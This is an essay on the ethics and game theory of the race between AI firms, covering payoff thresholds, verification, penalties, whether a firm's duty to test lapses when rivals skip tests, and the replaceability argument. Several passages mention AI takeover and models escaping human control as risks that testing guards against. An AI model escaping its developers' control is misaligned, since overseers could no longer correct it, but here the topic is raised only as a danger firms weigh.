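Ash's figure of 50 percent is right only if catastrophe is exactly as bad as winning is good. If catastrophe is nine times as bad, a 10 percent risk is enough to turn the prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt, and if it is 99 times as bad, a 1 percent risk is. A commenter objected that leaders may not weigh the outcomes this way, because someone who expects superintelligence to cure ageing may see the race as a chance to live almost indefinitely.

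This threshold does not depend on how bad it is to lose, since nobody loses if nobody builds. But if firms agree only to be careful, there will still be a winner and a loser. If the loser's payoff in the two-firm example were −100 instead of 0, both thresholds would double, to about 89 and 800. Fear of losing can therefore put careful competitors back in a prisoner's dilemma, even though it would not undermine a complete pause.

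For a firm that cares only about profit, the prisoner's dilemma seems more likely, because the firm cannot lose more than everything it has. If that is worth three times the prize, or 300 in the example, even a 10 percent chance of ruin makes x only 30. Its managers may see things differently if they fear for their own lives. As the LessWrong post points out, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Elon Musk have both put the risk of an AI takeover at 10 percent or more. Those estimates cover AI as a whole, while x depends only on the danger that haste adds. Still, someone who thought racing added even a few percentage points to the risk of human extinction could easily put x above 44, and perhaps above 400.

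The same firm may therefore be playing different games over different dangers. If its model helps a criminal attack a hospital, most of the loss falls on strangers, and the firm is probably in a prisoner's dilemma. If its model might escape human control, the firm may well be in an assurance game. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) likewise suggests that adding cumulative existential and other systemic risks to a model of an AI race could create conditions for cooperation.

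An assurance game can fail because a single firm underestimates the danger, even if the danger itself has not changed. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) warn in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* that apparent success in making AI behave as intended could make governments and companies complacent. A firm that wrongly believed x had fallen from 100 to 30 would race even against a rival it trusted. The rival would then have to race too, even though its own estimate was still 100, because at that value the best reply to a fast firm is to be fast.

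Firms that agree about the danger may still respond to it differently if one is well ahead. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, model two states that either race, with a 15 percent risk of catastrophe if the racer wins, or pause to make their work as safe as possible. Suppose the winner takes everything, speed strongly affects who wins, and a catastrophe is twice as bad as winning is good. If the states are level, the paper's formulas give an assurance game. But if one state would win nine times in ten at equal speeds, that leader does best to pause and the laggard does best to race, whatever the other does. Roussel and colleagues call this subversion. Assurance would not help here, because it would change neither state's best choice.

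### Information, verification and penalties

Firms in an assurance game need reasons to believe each other. At x = 100, a firm will race if it thinks its rival is 30 percent likely to be careful, but not if it thinks the chance is 40 percent, so a small amount of information could change its decision. A public promise to be careful may not be enough, because even a firm that plans to race would like its rival to believe that promise. A fast firm can expect 0 against a careful rival and −50 against a fast one.

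In a prisoner's dilemma, information about the rival's behaviour does not change a firm's best choice. At x = 20, a firm gains 22 by being fast if its rival is careful, 38 if its rival is fast, and something in between if it is unsure which. Even a firm that is certain its rival will run every test therefore gains by skipping its own.

Information about the danger can put the firms in an assurance game, for example if both believe that x is 20 and researchers convince them that it is 100. Askell and colleagues therefore recommend correcting the mistaken beliefs that safety and security risks can be ignored and that firms' interests conflict more than they do. This works only if the danger falls on the firms themselves, because better research into a risk to other people may not change x.

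Verification makes a claim about behaviour harder to fake. Suppose a firm thinks its rival is 30 percent likely to be careful, and an inspector can tell a careful firm from a careless one four times in five. If the inspector reports that the rival is careful, the probability rises to

(0.3 × 0.8) / (0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.2),

or about 63 percent, well above the 37.5 percent the firm needs at x = 100. Katzke and Futerman make the same point about treaties: inspections can be far from perfect and still allow cooperation, because countries that prefer mutual restraint need only enough confidence, not certainty. As they explain, verification leaves the payoffs alone. For that reason, it cannot solve a prisoner's dilemma by itself.

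Inspections can reveal secrets. Coe and Vaynman argue that arms control is rare mainly because monitoring thorough enough to prove compliance often exposes a country's military weaknesses. Katzke and Futerman, who draw on this work, expect the problem to be smaller for a ban on superintelligence, since such a project would need huge data centres that other countries can see. It is harder to check whether a firm is careful, because satellite photographs of a data centre cannot show whether the firm spent enough time looking for dangerous behaviour, and an inspector who finds out may learn how to copy the model. Askell and colleagues suggest that firms open up step by step, for example by explaining their release decisions or letting outsiders visit their laboratories, so that neither side can gain much by cheating at any one stage.

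Penalties change the payoffs, so they can work in both games. At x = 20, a fine of 10 would achieve nothing, because each firm would still do better by being fast. A fine of more than 22 turns the prisoner's dilemma into an assurance game, and a fine of more than 38 makes care the best choice whatever the rival does. If inspectors catch only half of the fast firms, the fines must be twice as large, so better verification allows smaller penalties. In the assurance game at x = 100, any fine reduces the trust a firm needs, and a fine of more than 30 removes the need for trust. Rewards for careful firms have the same effect. Askell and colleagues mention early access to the newest computing hardware as one possible reward.

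Katzke and Futerman doubt that any realistic commitment between states could outweigh the fear of destruction. Firms are easier to bind, because a government can fine them or stop them from selling a product. Nuclear operators set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations to inspect their plants and share good practice. Askell and colleagues report that the institute is widely considered more successful than Responsible Care, a similar programme in the American chemical industry. They suggest this may be because the institute has an agreement with a government regulator, which can monitor the programme and impose meaningful sanctions.

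Repeated dealings can also create a penalty for racing. Abraham and colleagues consider countries that choose their speed each round until one of them develops AGI. Each country holds back until the other accelerates, and then accelerates for good. A country that accelerates first therefore profits from racing alone for only one round before the other joins in. If AGI has a 10 percent chance of arriving in each round, and any income before then is ignored, cooperation is possible with the numbers used earlier whenever the shared danger is above 4, instead of 40. Information helps here, even though each round alone is a prisoner's dilemma, because it lets each country punish the other for accelerating.

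This protection weakens as AGI gets closer. If the chance that AGI arrives in the next round is 90 percent, the danger must be above 36 percent to deter defection, because a country that defects will probably win before its rival can respond. Aschenbrenner's worry about a tight race is most convincing at that stage. Firms that notice each other's shortcuts only after a release face the same difficulty, so an inspection before the release helps them much more than a report published afterwards.

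## Whether the duty of restraint lapses when rivals ignore it

A manager who looks only at the payoffs and cannot trust her firm's rivals to be careful will often race. Racing may still be wrong, because duties often require people to act against their own interests. The duty of restraint is a firm's duty to take adequate precaution even when doing so makes it lose ground to rivals. Some people think such a duty holds only while others keep it too.

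### The argument for lapse

Four flatmates agree to take turns cleaning the kitchen, and three of them never do it. Hardly anyone would say that the fourth must go on cleaning every fourth week. She agreed to do her part in an arrangement that was supposed to benefit all of them, and the others have taken the benefit without doing the work. A racing AI firm can argue in the same way:

1. A firm's restraint is its share in a joint scheme for keeping the race safe.
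2. A share in a joint scheme binds a firm only if it has reasonable assurance that the others will do theirs.
3. AI firms do not have this assurance.
4. The duty of restraint therefore does not bind them at present.

The second step goes back to Thomas Hobbes. In *Of Other Lawes of Nature*, the fifteenth chapter of *Leviathan* (1651), he sets out rules that people need to live in peace, such as keeping agreements and treating others as equals. Hobbes holds that everyone must always want these rules to prevail, but has to act on them only with "sufficient security" that others will too. A person who kept them where no one else did would bring about his own "certain ruin", which would defeat the rules' purpose of preserving the people who follow them.

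Hobbes treats agreements similarly. If either side has reason to fear that the other will not perform, the agreement is void, and only a government that punishes cheats can remove the fear. But if the other side has already done its part, the agreement binds. Hobbes argues against the "Foole" who would break it whenever doing so benefited him. He reasons that people need allies to survive, and nobody who understood what the Foole was like would accept him as one.

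AI firms live under a government. Courts enforce their contracts, and the police would arrest a manager who sent thugs to a rival's laboratory. But the firms may lack assurance about how thoroughly their rivals test their models. Dees and Cramton (1991), in *Shrewd Bargaining on the Moral Frontier*, developed a version of Hobbes's argument for gaps like this one. They had noticed that business people and lawyers condone bluffing about price but not other lies. Few people will think worse of a seller who says she is in no hurry to sell her house when she must soon start a job a thousand miles away. People will think worse of her if she says the plumbing is sound when she knows it isn't, even if both lies cost the buyer about the same.

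Dees and Cramton explain this by saying that buyers have better grounds for trusting some claims than others. If a seller lies about the pipes, a plumber can find the fault and a court can punish the lie, so buyers have some grounds for relying on what the seller says about them. They lack those grounds when the seller names the lowest price he would accept, because nobody can establish what it really was. Dees and Cramton call such areas moral frontiers and propose two principles for them. Under the Mutual Trust Principle, it is unfair to require someone to bear a significant risk or cost for the sake of other people's interests or rights if she has no reasonable grounds for trusting that the relevant others would do the same. Under the Efficacy Principle, it is unfair to require a costly sacrifice that is unlikely to do its usual good, or that would benefit only people who would not make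 it themselves. They offer this as a coherent account of how fairly decent people in business reason, but they do not set out to promote it and say they have concerns about it.

The ethicist Ronald Green asked a broader question in *When is "Everyone's Doing It" A Moral Justification?* (1991). He distinguishes a justification, which means the agent does not deserve blame, from an excuse, which gives others a reason, such as the agent's ignorance, to withhold blame for an impermissible act. His five conditions for a justification concern, roughly, whether refraining would unavoidably do the agent serious harm, how much harm joining in would do to others, whether joining in would encourage more of the conduct, whether refraining would discourage it, and whether refraining would unavoidably hurt other people more than joining in would.

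An AI firm might meet the first condition, since Green counts being driven out of business as an unavoidable harm. The second is much harder to meet if skipping a test endangers hospital patients. The third is also difficult, because each early release gives the other firms another reason to hurry. The fifth resembles a separate argument, that a worse firm would win if this one held back.

Richard De George, another business ethicist, was not persuaded. His reply, *Green and Everybody's Doing It* (1991), begins by observing that children often try this argument on their parents and fail. Business people use it too when they say they may pay bribes in a country where everyone else does. When Abraham pleaded with God to spare Sodom and Gomorrah, he asked for mercy if ten just men could be found there. He did not argue that anyone was just for doing what everyone else did.

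De George is right that the number of people doing something does not by itself justify it, but Green's conditions do not rely on numbers alone. What other people do can change how much good one person achieves by refraining and how much she loses by it. The fourth flatmate stops cleaning because her work would no longer give her a clean kitchen and the people who would benefit from it are the ones who cheated her, not because three is a majority.

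### Who has a claim to the precaution

In the flat and in the house sale, the people who cannot be trusted are also the people who lose when someone stops being scrupulous. The idle flatmates have to live with the dirty kitchen, and the buyer who falls for a bluff was probably bluffing too, so their own conduct weakens any complaint they might make. In an AI race, the firm's rivals cannot be trusted, but much of the danger falls on other people, such as the hospital's patients. The rivals' conduct does not weaken the patients' complaint, because the patients have not skipped any tests.

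The main argument against lapse rejects the first step, at least for precautions that protect strangers. A firm owes it to hospital patients to test whether its model could help someone attack the hospital, and only the patients could release it from that duty. Hobbes makes a similar point about crime when he says that private people may forgive each other's debts but not robbery or violence, because these also injure the commonwealth. Likewise, a rival can release a firm from a promise made to that rival, but it cannot waive a patient's claim to safety.

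But Hobbes would not have accepted the whole argument. He defined injustice as breaking an agreement. If a master tells his servant to give money to a stranger and the servant keeps it, the stranger loses the money, but the servant has wronged only the master, whom he had agreed to obey. A strict follower of Hobbes could therefore say that an AI firm does not wrong the strangers it endangers until a law forbids it. Few people who argue that the duty lapses would go that far. The same view would also imply that sailors who landed on an island with no government would not wrong the islanders by using them for target practice.

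An example from Dees and Cramton counts against extending their principle to bystanders. In criticising Carr's comparison between business and poker, they imagine two people who invent a game of throwing knives from a tenth-floor window onto a busy street. Even if the rules encourage the players to aim at pedestrians, they do not justify throwing the knives. Throwing them would still be unjustified if one player wanted to stop but could not trust the other to stop as well.

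Their principle does not clearly explain why. The philosopher Alan Strudler objected that it would allow an entrepreneur to beat up or defraud an unscrupulous competitor to get his trade secrets. Dees and Cramton (1995), in *Deception and Mutual Trust*, answer that laws and institutions have "tamed" violence and fraud in a stable society, so the entrepreneur should call the police. They also revise the principle so that an obligation to refrain from regrettable conduct weakens, and may disappear, if people in that area of life have no reasonable grounds for trusting each other to refrain and anyone who refrained alone would face significant extra burdens or risks.

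The revision helps with Jones but not with a danger the law does not yet control. An honest paprika maker in Hungary could not trust his competitors to leave out the lead, and he would lose customers if only he left it out. Read literally, the revised principle weakens his obligation not to poison people. A natural repair is to apply the principle only to what someone owes the people he cannot trust. It would still explain why bluffing about a price seems acceptable, without weakening the paprika maker's obligation to the people who eat his paprika.

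Heath also denies that the duty lapses when rivals ignore it. A firm that pushes costs onto strangers is not producing the benefits that excuse competition, whether it was the first or the last in its industry to do so. He accepts that a good sport who refuses to copy a dirty opponent may often lose as a result.

Some forms of restraint are contributions to a joint scheme and work only if rivals contribute too. Suppose a firm's model has passed every test the firm could usefully run, but the firm holds it back for a month so that its rivals feel less pressure to hurry. If they use the month to overtake it and go on cutting their own tests, the delay has protected nobody, and the firm has no reason to repeat it. The argument that the duty lapses succeeds here, and it may cover much of what people mean when they ask AI firms to slow down, but it does not cover a firm's tests of its own model.

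Someone who thinks the duty lapses can reply that nobody owes strangers complete safety. Every driver puts pedestrians at some risk, and people accept this because removing all the risk would mean giving up too much. How much precaution a firm owes therefore depends partly on how much the firm must give up to provide it, and careless rivals increase that sacrifice. This reply is better than the appeal to a broken scheme because, on this view, the firm still owes the patients something and only the amount is in dispute.

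But most of the extra cost is a loss to the firm alone. Suppose three months of testing would cost a firm $200 million in profit, but only $50 million if its rivals were testing too. The firm loses an extra $150 million when its rivals don't test, but much of that profit goes to the rivals. The patients are in as much danger as before, and they have no reason to accept more danger so that one company makes a sale instead of another.

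### Four cases

Hockey players who went without helmets mainly risked their own heads. Any advantage a bareheaded player had came at the expense of opponents in helmets, so he took nothing from other bareheaded players. If players ever had a duty to one another to wear helmets, those who had stopped wearing them could not complain when another player stopped too. A player may still owe it to his family to be careful, but that duty doesn't depend on what other players wear.

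A cyclist who discovers that most of his competitors are doping and joins them takes no unfair advantage of those riders, since they would do the same to him. But he risks his own health, deceives the spectators and cheats any rider who is still clean, and there may be some even if his teammates say there are none. If he signed a declaration that he would ride clean, he also breaks his word to the organisers. Hobbes says that a fault serious enough to release someone from an agreement ought to have stopped him from making it, so a cyclist who knew about the doping when he signed cannot use it as an excuse. The argument that the duty lapses therefore applies only to what he owed the riders who dope.

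A haulier might stop checking his lorries' brakes because his competitors have stopped and can charge less. The pedestrians he might hit are not in the haulage business and have not agreed to the danger. The danger from his lorries also doesn't depend on whether his competitors check theirs. If his competitors' lorries kill two people a year and his own would kill a third, checking his brakes still saves the third person, so his duty to check is as strong as it was when everyone did.

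Whether a factory should refrain from pouring waste into an already poisoned river depends on how much further harm the waste would do to others. If the fish are all dead and nobody uses the water, another tonne may do no further damage. The philosopher Kurt Baier, whom Green quotes, reasoned that the only point of refraining from such conduct is to avert its bad consequences, and that "there is no reason why I should make a sacrifice" if these will come about anyway. But if villagers downstream drink the water and each tonne adds to their risk of cancer, the factory may do as much harm as it would by polluting a clean river. Its waste might also delay the river's recovery. The owner gains from believing that the river is past saving, so he should have good evidence before he acts on that belief.

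The duty lapsed in these cases only if the people who stood to lose had broken it themselves, or if keeping it would have achieved nothing. A frontier AI firm can seldom claim that the public has broken the duty. It can sometimes claim more plausibly that restraint would achieve nothing, because some of its dangers resemble the lorry's and others the river's. If the firm's own model might escape its control or give patients dangerous medical advice, testing that model prevents harm no matter what rivals sell. But a criminal who wants help with an attack can try one model after another, so one firm's restraint may achieve little if a rival's model will help.

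Suppose an untested model has a 40 percent chance of helping someone plan a serious attack, and testing lowers this to 10 percent. Suppose also that the models fail independently. If the firm has no rivals, its tests reduce the chance that he gets help from 40 percent to 10. With one rival that doesn't test, they reduce it from 64 percent (1 − 0.6²) to 46 percent (1 − 0.9 × 0.6). With four such rivals, they reduce it only from about 92 percent to 88. Testing does much less good when rivals are careless, but taking four percentage points off the chance of a serious attack may still be worth three months of work. If a rival had already released a model that always helped, testing for this danger would achieve nothing, but the firm would still have reason to test for others.

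### The problem of second best

A firm's caution might even make things worse. Heath's critics point out that meeting one condition for efficiency may not help while another is unmet. Richard Lipsey and Kelvin Lancaster published this result, the theorem of second best, in 1956. Suppose a railway causes $2 of pollution for each load it carries, a lorry causes $5, and neither pays for it. The railway raises its price by $2 to reflect the damage, and 50 loads move to the road. Pollution costs rise by $150, and the customers who switched are worse off because they preferred the railway at its old price. Correcting the railway's price has made the market less efficient because the lorries' price is still wrong.

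Heath uses the theorem against Milton Friedman, who assumed that an economy as close as possible to perfect competition would also be as close as possible to perfect efficiency. A racing firm could use the same theorem against Heath's own rules. It may argue that if careful firms can make a careless market worse, efficiency no longer gives it a reason to be careful.

The railway only raised its price, and its trains were as dirty as before. A precaution that makes the service itself safer is less likely to backfire. Suppose two hauliers each make 100,000 trips a year. A haulier has three accidents per 100,000 trips if he does not check his brakes and one if he does. If neither checks, there are six accidents a year. If one starts to check and keeps all his customers, there are four. But he may have to charge more. If he loses half of his trips to his competitor, there are five accidents,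 and if he loses all of them, there are six again.

In this example, the haulier's checks never make the roads more dangerous. They could do so only if his customers went to someone even more careless than he would have been without them, or if his competitor responded by taking less care. The same is true of AI firms, and race models differ on whether rivals speed up or slow down when one firm becomes more careful. The theorem of second best shows that a firm cannot assume its restraint will do good, but it gives no reason to expect harm. A firm that relies on the theorem therefore needs evidence about where its customers would go and what its rivals would do.

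The haulier who would lose every customer is a hard case for a theory based on efficiency. Checking his brakes would bankrupt him, and there would still be six accidents a year, so Heath's approach seems to give him no reason to do it. Someone who thinks he owes safe brakes to the people he drives past will say he must check them or stop driving, even if another driver then kills as many people as he would have.

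### Fair shares

Even if restraint is a firm's share of a joint scheme, that share does not automatically fall to nothing when other firms fail to do theirs. It might stay the same or grow. Philosophers have mostly discussed this through rescue cases. Kugelberg and Stemplowska, in *Partial Compliance Theory*, describe a case of Peter Singer's about ten drowning children. Ten adults are standing by the pond, and any one of them could rescue every child. If everyone helps, each adult needs to save only one child, but nine walk away and the tenth has to decide how many to save.

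Liam Murphy thinks the tenth adult has to save only one child. In his view, the duty to help people in need belongs collectively to everyone who could help, and each person owes only a fair share of it. It would be unfair to make the tenth adult do more because the others did less. David Miller reaches a similar conclusion because the nine adults who left are responsible agents, so they are still answerable for the other nine children. If a fallen tree had kept them from the water, only the tenth adult could be.

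Many people find this hard to accept when the other children are within reach. *Fair Shares and Others' Responsibilities* (2008), a blog post, replies to Murphy that the people in need should not have to suffer for others' moral failings either, and that they stand to suffer much more than the rescuer. The tenth adult has a fair complaint against the nine who left, but the children did nothing to cause it. Kugelberg and Stemplowska add that Murphy must fix everyone's share at a particular moment. If the adults arrive one by one, it is unclear which moment he should choose.

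Having to make up for others' refusal to help can still be seriously unfair. Finley (2023), in *Slack Taking and Burden Dumping*, notes that if everyone who could rescue people from disease, disaster, poverty and violence did their fair share, no one's share would be large. A person who tried to do everyone else's share as well might have nothing left. Some philosophers have considered a middle position, on which a person must do more than their fair share when others refuse to help, but less than if the others had been unable to help.

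Miller (2013), in *Taking up the slack?*, applies the question to fishing quotas. To use invented figures, suppose a sea can supply 100 tonnes of fish a year and ten countries have agreed to catch 10 tonnes each, but one catches 20. If the others' duties grow, they must cut to about 8.9 tonnes each to bring the total back to 100. If their duties stay the same, they may keep catching 10 each and let the stock decline slowly. If their duties lapse, they may also catch 20 each, and the fish will soon be gone. The answer may change if six countries catch 20 tonnes each. The total is then 120 tonnes even if the other four catch nothing, so those four cannot save the stock and have less reason to keep to their quotas.

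Neither Murphy nor Miller supports the racing firm. On their views, the tenth adult may leave after saving one child, but not before. Murphy also limits his view to duties to help, which he contrasts with duties not to harm, which each person has separately and in full. One person's duty not to push children into the pond doesn't shrink when someone else pushes one in. A firm that releases a dangerous model is creating a danger, not failing to rescue people from one, so it cannot use a fair-share argument to justify doing less testing.

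Murphy and Miller's views matter more for what a careful firm should do about its rivals' models. Suppose the firm finds a cheap way to stop models from helping with break-ins. It has already made its own model safe, so on Murphy's view it may have done its share. But if it could protect many patients by giving the method to its rivals at little cost to itself, it is much like an adult who has saved one child and could reach another from the bank. If protecting the patients would take most of its research budget, it has a better case that the rivals should pay.

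### Whether likely failure is an excuse

Heath takes competitive pressure more seriously than his strict rule suggests. A surgeon who performs unnecessary operations puts no pressure on other surgeons to do the same, but a firm that cuts corners pressures every competitor to follow. A firm that acts ethically may then lose, and losing in business can have severe consequences. Heath concludes that a rival's misconduct gives a firm that copies it "at best an excuse for doing so, never a justification".

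Unlike a firm with a justification, which has nothing to put right, a firm with an excuse has still wronged the people it endangered. It should compensate anyone it injures and stop once the pressure eases, and it has no grounds for complaint if a regulator makes it stop sooner.

The strength of the excuse depends on what failure would mean. Hobbes was thinking of people who would die if they kept the rules while others broke them, and a firm does not die in that sense. When it closes, its investors lose money, its staff look for other work, and another company may buy its computers and models. These harms are real, and Green thinks that someone responsible for others in a firm may sometimes even be obliged to join in a bad practice to protect them. But investors knew that they might lose their money, and AI engineers can usually find new jobs. A haulier who owns one lorry and would lose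 his home has a better excuse than the managers of a well-funded AI firm, but even his would not excuse putting other people in much danger. English law does not allow duress as a defence to murder, even when the killer acted under a threat of death.

A firm can also lose the lead without failing. Dees and Cramton's revised principle counts only the extra costs that a firm bears because it cannot trust the others. Suppose a careful firm would have a 30 percent chance of closing if all its rivals were careful, and a 40 percent chance if they were not. Only ten percentage points of the risk then come from its rivals' carelessness, and the rest is the ordinary risk of competing. Dees and Cramton also distinguish bearing a cost from missing a benefit, though they admit that the line can be hard to draw. A firm in third place that cuts its tests in the hope of taking the lead is seeking a benefit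 it never had.

Managers are not well placed to judge any of this. They may own shares in the firm, and they can easily persuade themselves that it will collapse if they wait. One of Hobbes's laws of nature is that nobody is a fit judge in his own cause, and he added that however fit someone was, equal treatment would require letting the other side judge too. Such mistakes also spread. Cramton and Dees (1993), in *Promoting Honesty in Negotiation*, hold that much of the undesirable deception in negotiation is largely due to people who suspect others of bad conduct and feel justified in protecting themselves. If each AI firm cuts its tests because it suspects the others of doing so, the suspicions will come true even if they were false at the start.

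Heath concedes that competitive pressure would probably prevent any corporation from following all of his rules in the near term, and he presents them as an ideal. A critic may answer that firms have no duty to follow rules they cannot follow. That may be true of a complete code of conduct for business, but a firm can always avoid releasing a model that it has not tested for serious dangers, even if it has to leave the market to do so.

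### What a firm still owes

When a duty to rivals lapses, or a firm has a good excuse for breaking a duty to strangers, other duties take its place. Hobbes held that people without security must still seek peace and be willing to give up their freedom to harm others if the others do the same. Dees and Cramton turn this into a general obligation to push back the moral frontier where that seems feasible. Their examples of how people have done this include building a reputation for answering like with like, putting both sides at risk if either cheats, and setting up private bodies to settle disputes. Their later article adds money-back guarantees, which give a buyer reason to trust a seller he has never met.

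A racing firm can begin by sincerely offering to run specific tests if its rivals run them too. The firm loses little if they refuse. If they accept and the firm can check that they are keeping their word, it no longer has a reason to skip the tests.

The firm can also disclose the risks it is taking. If it has not had time to test whether its model can break into a certain kind of hospital software, it can warn the software's maker before the release so the maker can look for weaknesses. The warning may embarrass the firm and put off some customers, but it need not delay the launch, so the rivals' speed is a poor reason for keeping quiet. A public warning that described a weakness in detail could help criminals, so the firm should give such details to the maker privately.

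Supporting binding rules matters most when no firm can be careful alone without losing out to its rivals. One of Heath's rules is that firms must not oppose changes in the law that would correct a market failure. The American oil industry fought the ban on leaded petrol, and car makers lobbied against compulsory seat belts, safety glass and catalytic converters. Heath calls this doubly unethical, because the firms profited from a market failure and then spent money to preserve it. The hockey player who played without a helmet because the others did could say in his defence that he would have accepted a league rule requiring helmets. An AI firm that blames its rivals for its own skipped tests loses that defence if it works to defeat a law that would make all of them test.

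## Whether a firm may race because a worse one would win

A firm can accept that it has a duty to take adequate precautions to protect strangers, whatever its rivals do, and still believe that it should race. It may argue that if it stayed out, a more careless firm would win and put the same strangers in greater danger. This is the replaceability argument, the argument that a firm may do something risky because a worse firm would otherwise do it. A firm that argues this way claims that racing is the best way to carry out its duty.

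### Why Anthropic builds AI

Anthropic has defended its own existence this way for years. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which describes how Anthropic wants its models to behave, calls the company's position "a calculated bet". Anthropic builds AI even though it thinks the technology may be one of the most dangerous in history. It argues that if powerful AI is coming regardless, it is better to have safety-focused developers at the frontier than developers who care less about safety.

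Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) explains why the company studies safety on large models as well as small, cheap ones. It argues that the most serious dangers may appear only in systems close to human ability, and that some safety methods work only on large models. If future models turn out to be very dangerous, someone will also need access to one to prove it. Anthropic acknowledged that this research could speed up the release of dangerous technology. It trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022, used it for safety research, and began releasing Claude only after the gap between it and the best public models had narrowed.

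Anthropic's chief executive relies more on a hoped-for race to the top, in which rivals match the company's safety practices. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) writes that other firms can copy the safety methods Anthropic publishes. When someone joins Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why, and he says those companies almost always become more interested in the practice. This could make the overall risk from AI lower than if Anthropic did not exist. The worse developer could also be a government. In an earlier essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Amodei writes that one danger of not building AI is that authoritarian governments will have it instead.

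Other firms reason similarly. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, thinks companies like OpenAI and Anthropic believe they can do good with AI only by staying at the frontier (Fortune, 2026).

The argument has five premises:

1. Other firms will build powerful AI whether or not this one does.
2. This firm is less likely than they are to cause a disaster.
3. By taking part, it takes the place of more dangerous firms or makes them safer.
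4. Its presence does not speed up the race enough to cancel the benefit.
5. A firm may do something dangerous if this leaves people in less danger overall.

The first four are claims of fact, and the last is a moral claim that philosophers were debating long before anyone built a chatbot.

### George, Jim and the bandits

In *A Critique of Utilitarianism* (1973), the philosopher Bernard Williams describes George, an unemployed chemist with poor health and small children. An older colleague can get him a post in a laboratory that researches chemical and biological weapons, which George opposes. The colleague points out that refusing will not close the laboratory, and that the post will go to another chemist who has no such scruples and would push the research along faster.

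Utilitarians, who judge an act by its effect on everyone's welfare, seem bound to tell George to take the job. Williams doubted this answer. He thought each of us is specially responsible for what we do, rather than for what others do. If George had to give up his deepest convictions whenever someone else's plans made that useful, he would hardly be living his own life. Williams called this demand an attack on George's integrity.

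But Williams thought people may sometimes do harm to prevent something worse. In his other example, a traveller called Jim comes upon soldiers who are about to shoot twenty villagers. Their captain offers to free nineteen of them if Jim shoots one. Williams thought Jim probably should, though he denied that this was obvious. The man Jim shoots would have died anyway, so no villager is worse off than if Jim had refused.

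Joining an AI race resembles Jim's choice if it lowers the danger for everybody. Integrity is also a weaker objection for a company than for George, since a firm founded to build AI has no lifelong conviction against building it, though its engineers may.

Jonathan Glover examined a related excuse in *It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It* (1975). A hundred armed bandits come upon a hundred villagers at lunch, each with a bowl of a hundred beans, and each bandit takes one bowl. The next week, each bandit instead takes a single bean from every bowl. No villager could notice what any one bandit did, but they all go just as hungry as before. Glover concluded that each bandit is responsible for a share of the harm, even when he spreads it across many victims. An engineer who says that her own work hardly speeds up the race is making the bandits' excuse. A firm that uses the replaceability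 argument is instead claiming that if it does not take the bean, a greedier bandit will take two. Counting shares of harm does not answer this claim, because the villagers would have more to eat if the firm took the bean than if the greedier bandit took two.

Later philosophers applied this reasoning to ordinary careers. William MacAskill argued in *Replaceability, Career Choice, and Making a Difference* (2014) that people choosing a job should consider what would happen if someone else took it. This can favour a well-paid but controversial job if the person who takes it gives much of the pay to charity. However, the person who misses out on the job may do similar work elsewhere. If George takes the post, the zealous chemist may join another weapons laboratory, and then both will be making weapons.

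An everyday case suggests when a lesser wrong is permissible. A man who has had six drinks is about to drive home from a party with a friend who has had two. If she can call a taxi, she should. If she can't, and can't take away his keys either, she may drive instead, and the pedestrians on their route would want her to. She still has to drive as carefully as she can. If he gets into another car and drives off anyway, she has only put a second drunk driver on the road.

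### When joining the race lowers the risk

Suppose a rival working alone has a 10 percent chance of causing a disaster. A firm with half that risk enters and wins half the time. If only the winner can cause a disaster and the race changes neither firm's risk, the total falls to

0.5 × 10% + 0.5 × 5% = 7.5%.

But competition may make both firms hurry. If it multiplies both risks by 1.6, the rival's becomes 16 percent, the entrant's 8 percent, and the total 12 percent. The entrant is still twice as safe as its rival, but the public would have been better off without it. Entry breaks even when the multiplier m brings the total back to 10 percent:

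7.5m = 10, so m ≈ 1.33.

More generally, if the entrant wins with probability w and has k times the rival's risk, the break-even multiplier is

m = 1 / (1 − w(1 − k)).

The table gives its value for different entrants.

| Entrant's risk | Wins 20% of the time | Wins 50% | Wins 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.25 | 2.00 | 5.00 |
| Half the rival's | 1.11 | 1.33 | 1.67 |
| Four-fifths of the rival's | 1.04 | 1.11 | 1.19 |

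A firm that is only slightly safer, or unlikely to win, can therefore justify entering only if it hardly affects the race. Nobody has measured the multiplier for a real AI firm. In the model of Armstrong and colleagues, with μ = 1 and enmity of 1, a third team raises the chance of disaster from 1/2 to 2/3, which is a multiplier of 1.33. An entrant half as dangerous as its two rivals that won a third of the time could afford only 1.2. (The teams in that model are all alike, so this is a rough comparison.)

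The effect of joining a race also depends on which rival the firm displaces. Suppose a careful firm with a 4 percent risk and a reckless one with a 16 percent risk each win half the time, so the overall risk is 10 percent. A newcomer with an 8 percent risk joins and wins 40 percent of the time. If it takes all those wins from the reckless firm, the overall risk falls to 6.8 percent. If it takes them all from the careful firm, the overall risk rises to 11.6 percent, even though the newcomer's own risk is below the original 10 percent. A company that attracts staff and customers by its reputation for safety may well draw them from the next most careful company.

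For some dangers, a firm that joins the race adds to the risk from its rivals instead of replacing it. A criminal, for example, can try one model after another, whichever firm is ahead. If one model poses a 10 percent risk and another an independent 5 percent risk, the combined risk is 14.5 percent. The replaceability argument works best for dangers that only the leading system creates, such as a takeover by an AI far more capable than the rest.

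The firm can also lower the total by making its rivals safer, as Anthropic hopes to. In the example where the race multiplies both risks by 1.6, the firm's entry leaves the total unchanged if the rival copies enough of its methods to cut the rival's risk by a quarter, from 16 percent to 12. If the rival cuts its risk further, the firm's entry makes everyone safer, even though it sped up the race.

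### How far the argument goes

A firm can have a good reason to enter a race without having one to lead it. Amodei concedes that a leading firm has more influence over the others but also "accelerates the field". Suppose the firm would win 30 percent of the time if it followed close behind, and would multiply the risks by 1.1. If it led, it would win half the time and multiply them by 1.4. Assume the same starting risks as before, 10 percent if the worse firm wins and 5 percent if this one does. Following then lowers the total risk from 10 percent to about 9.4, while leading raises it to 10.5.

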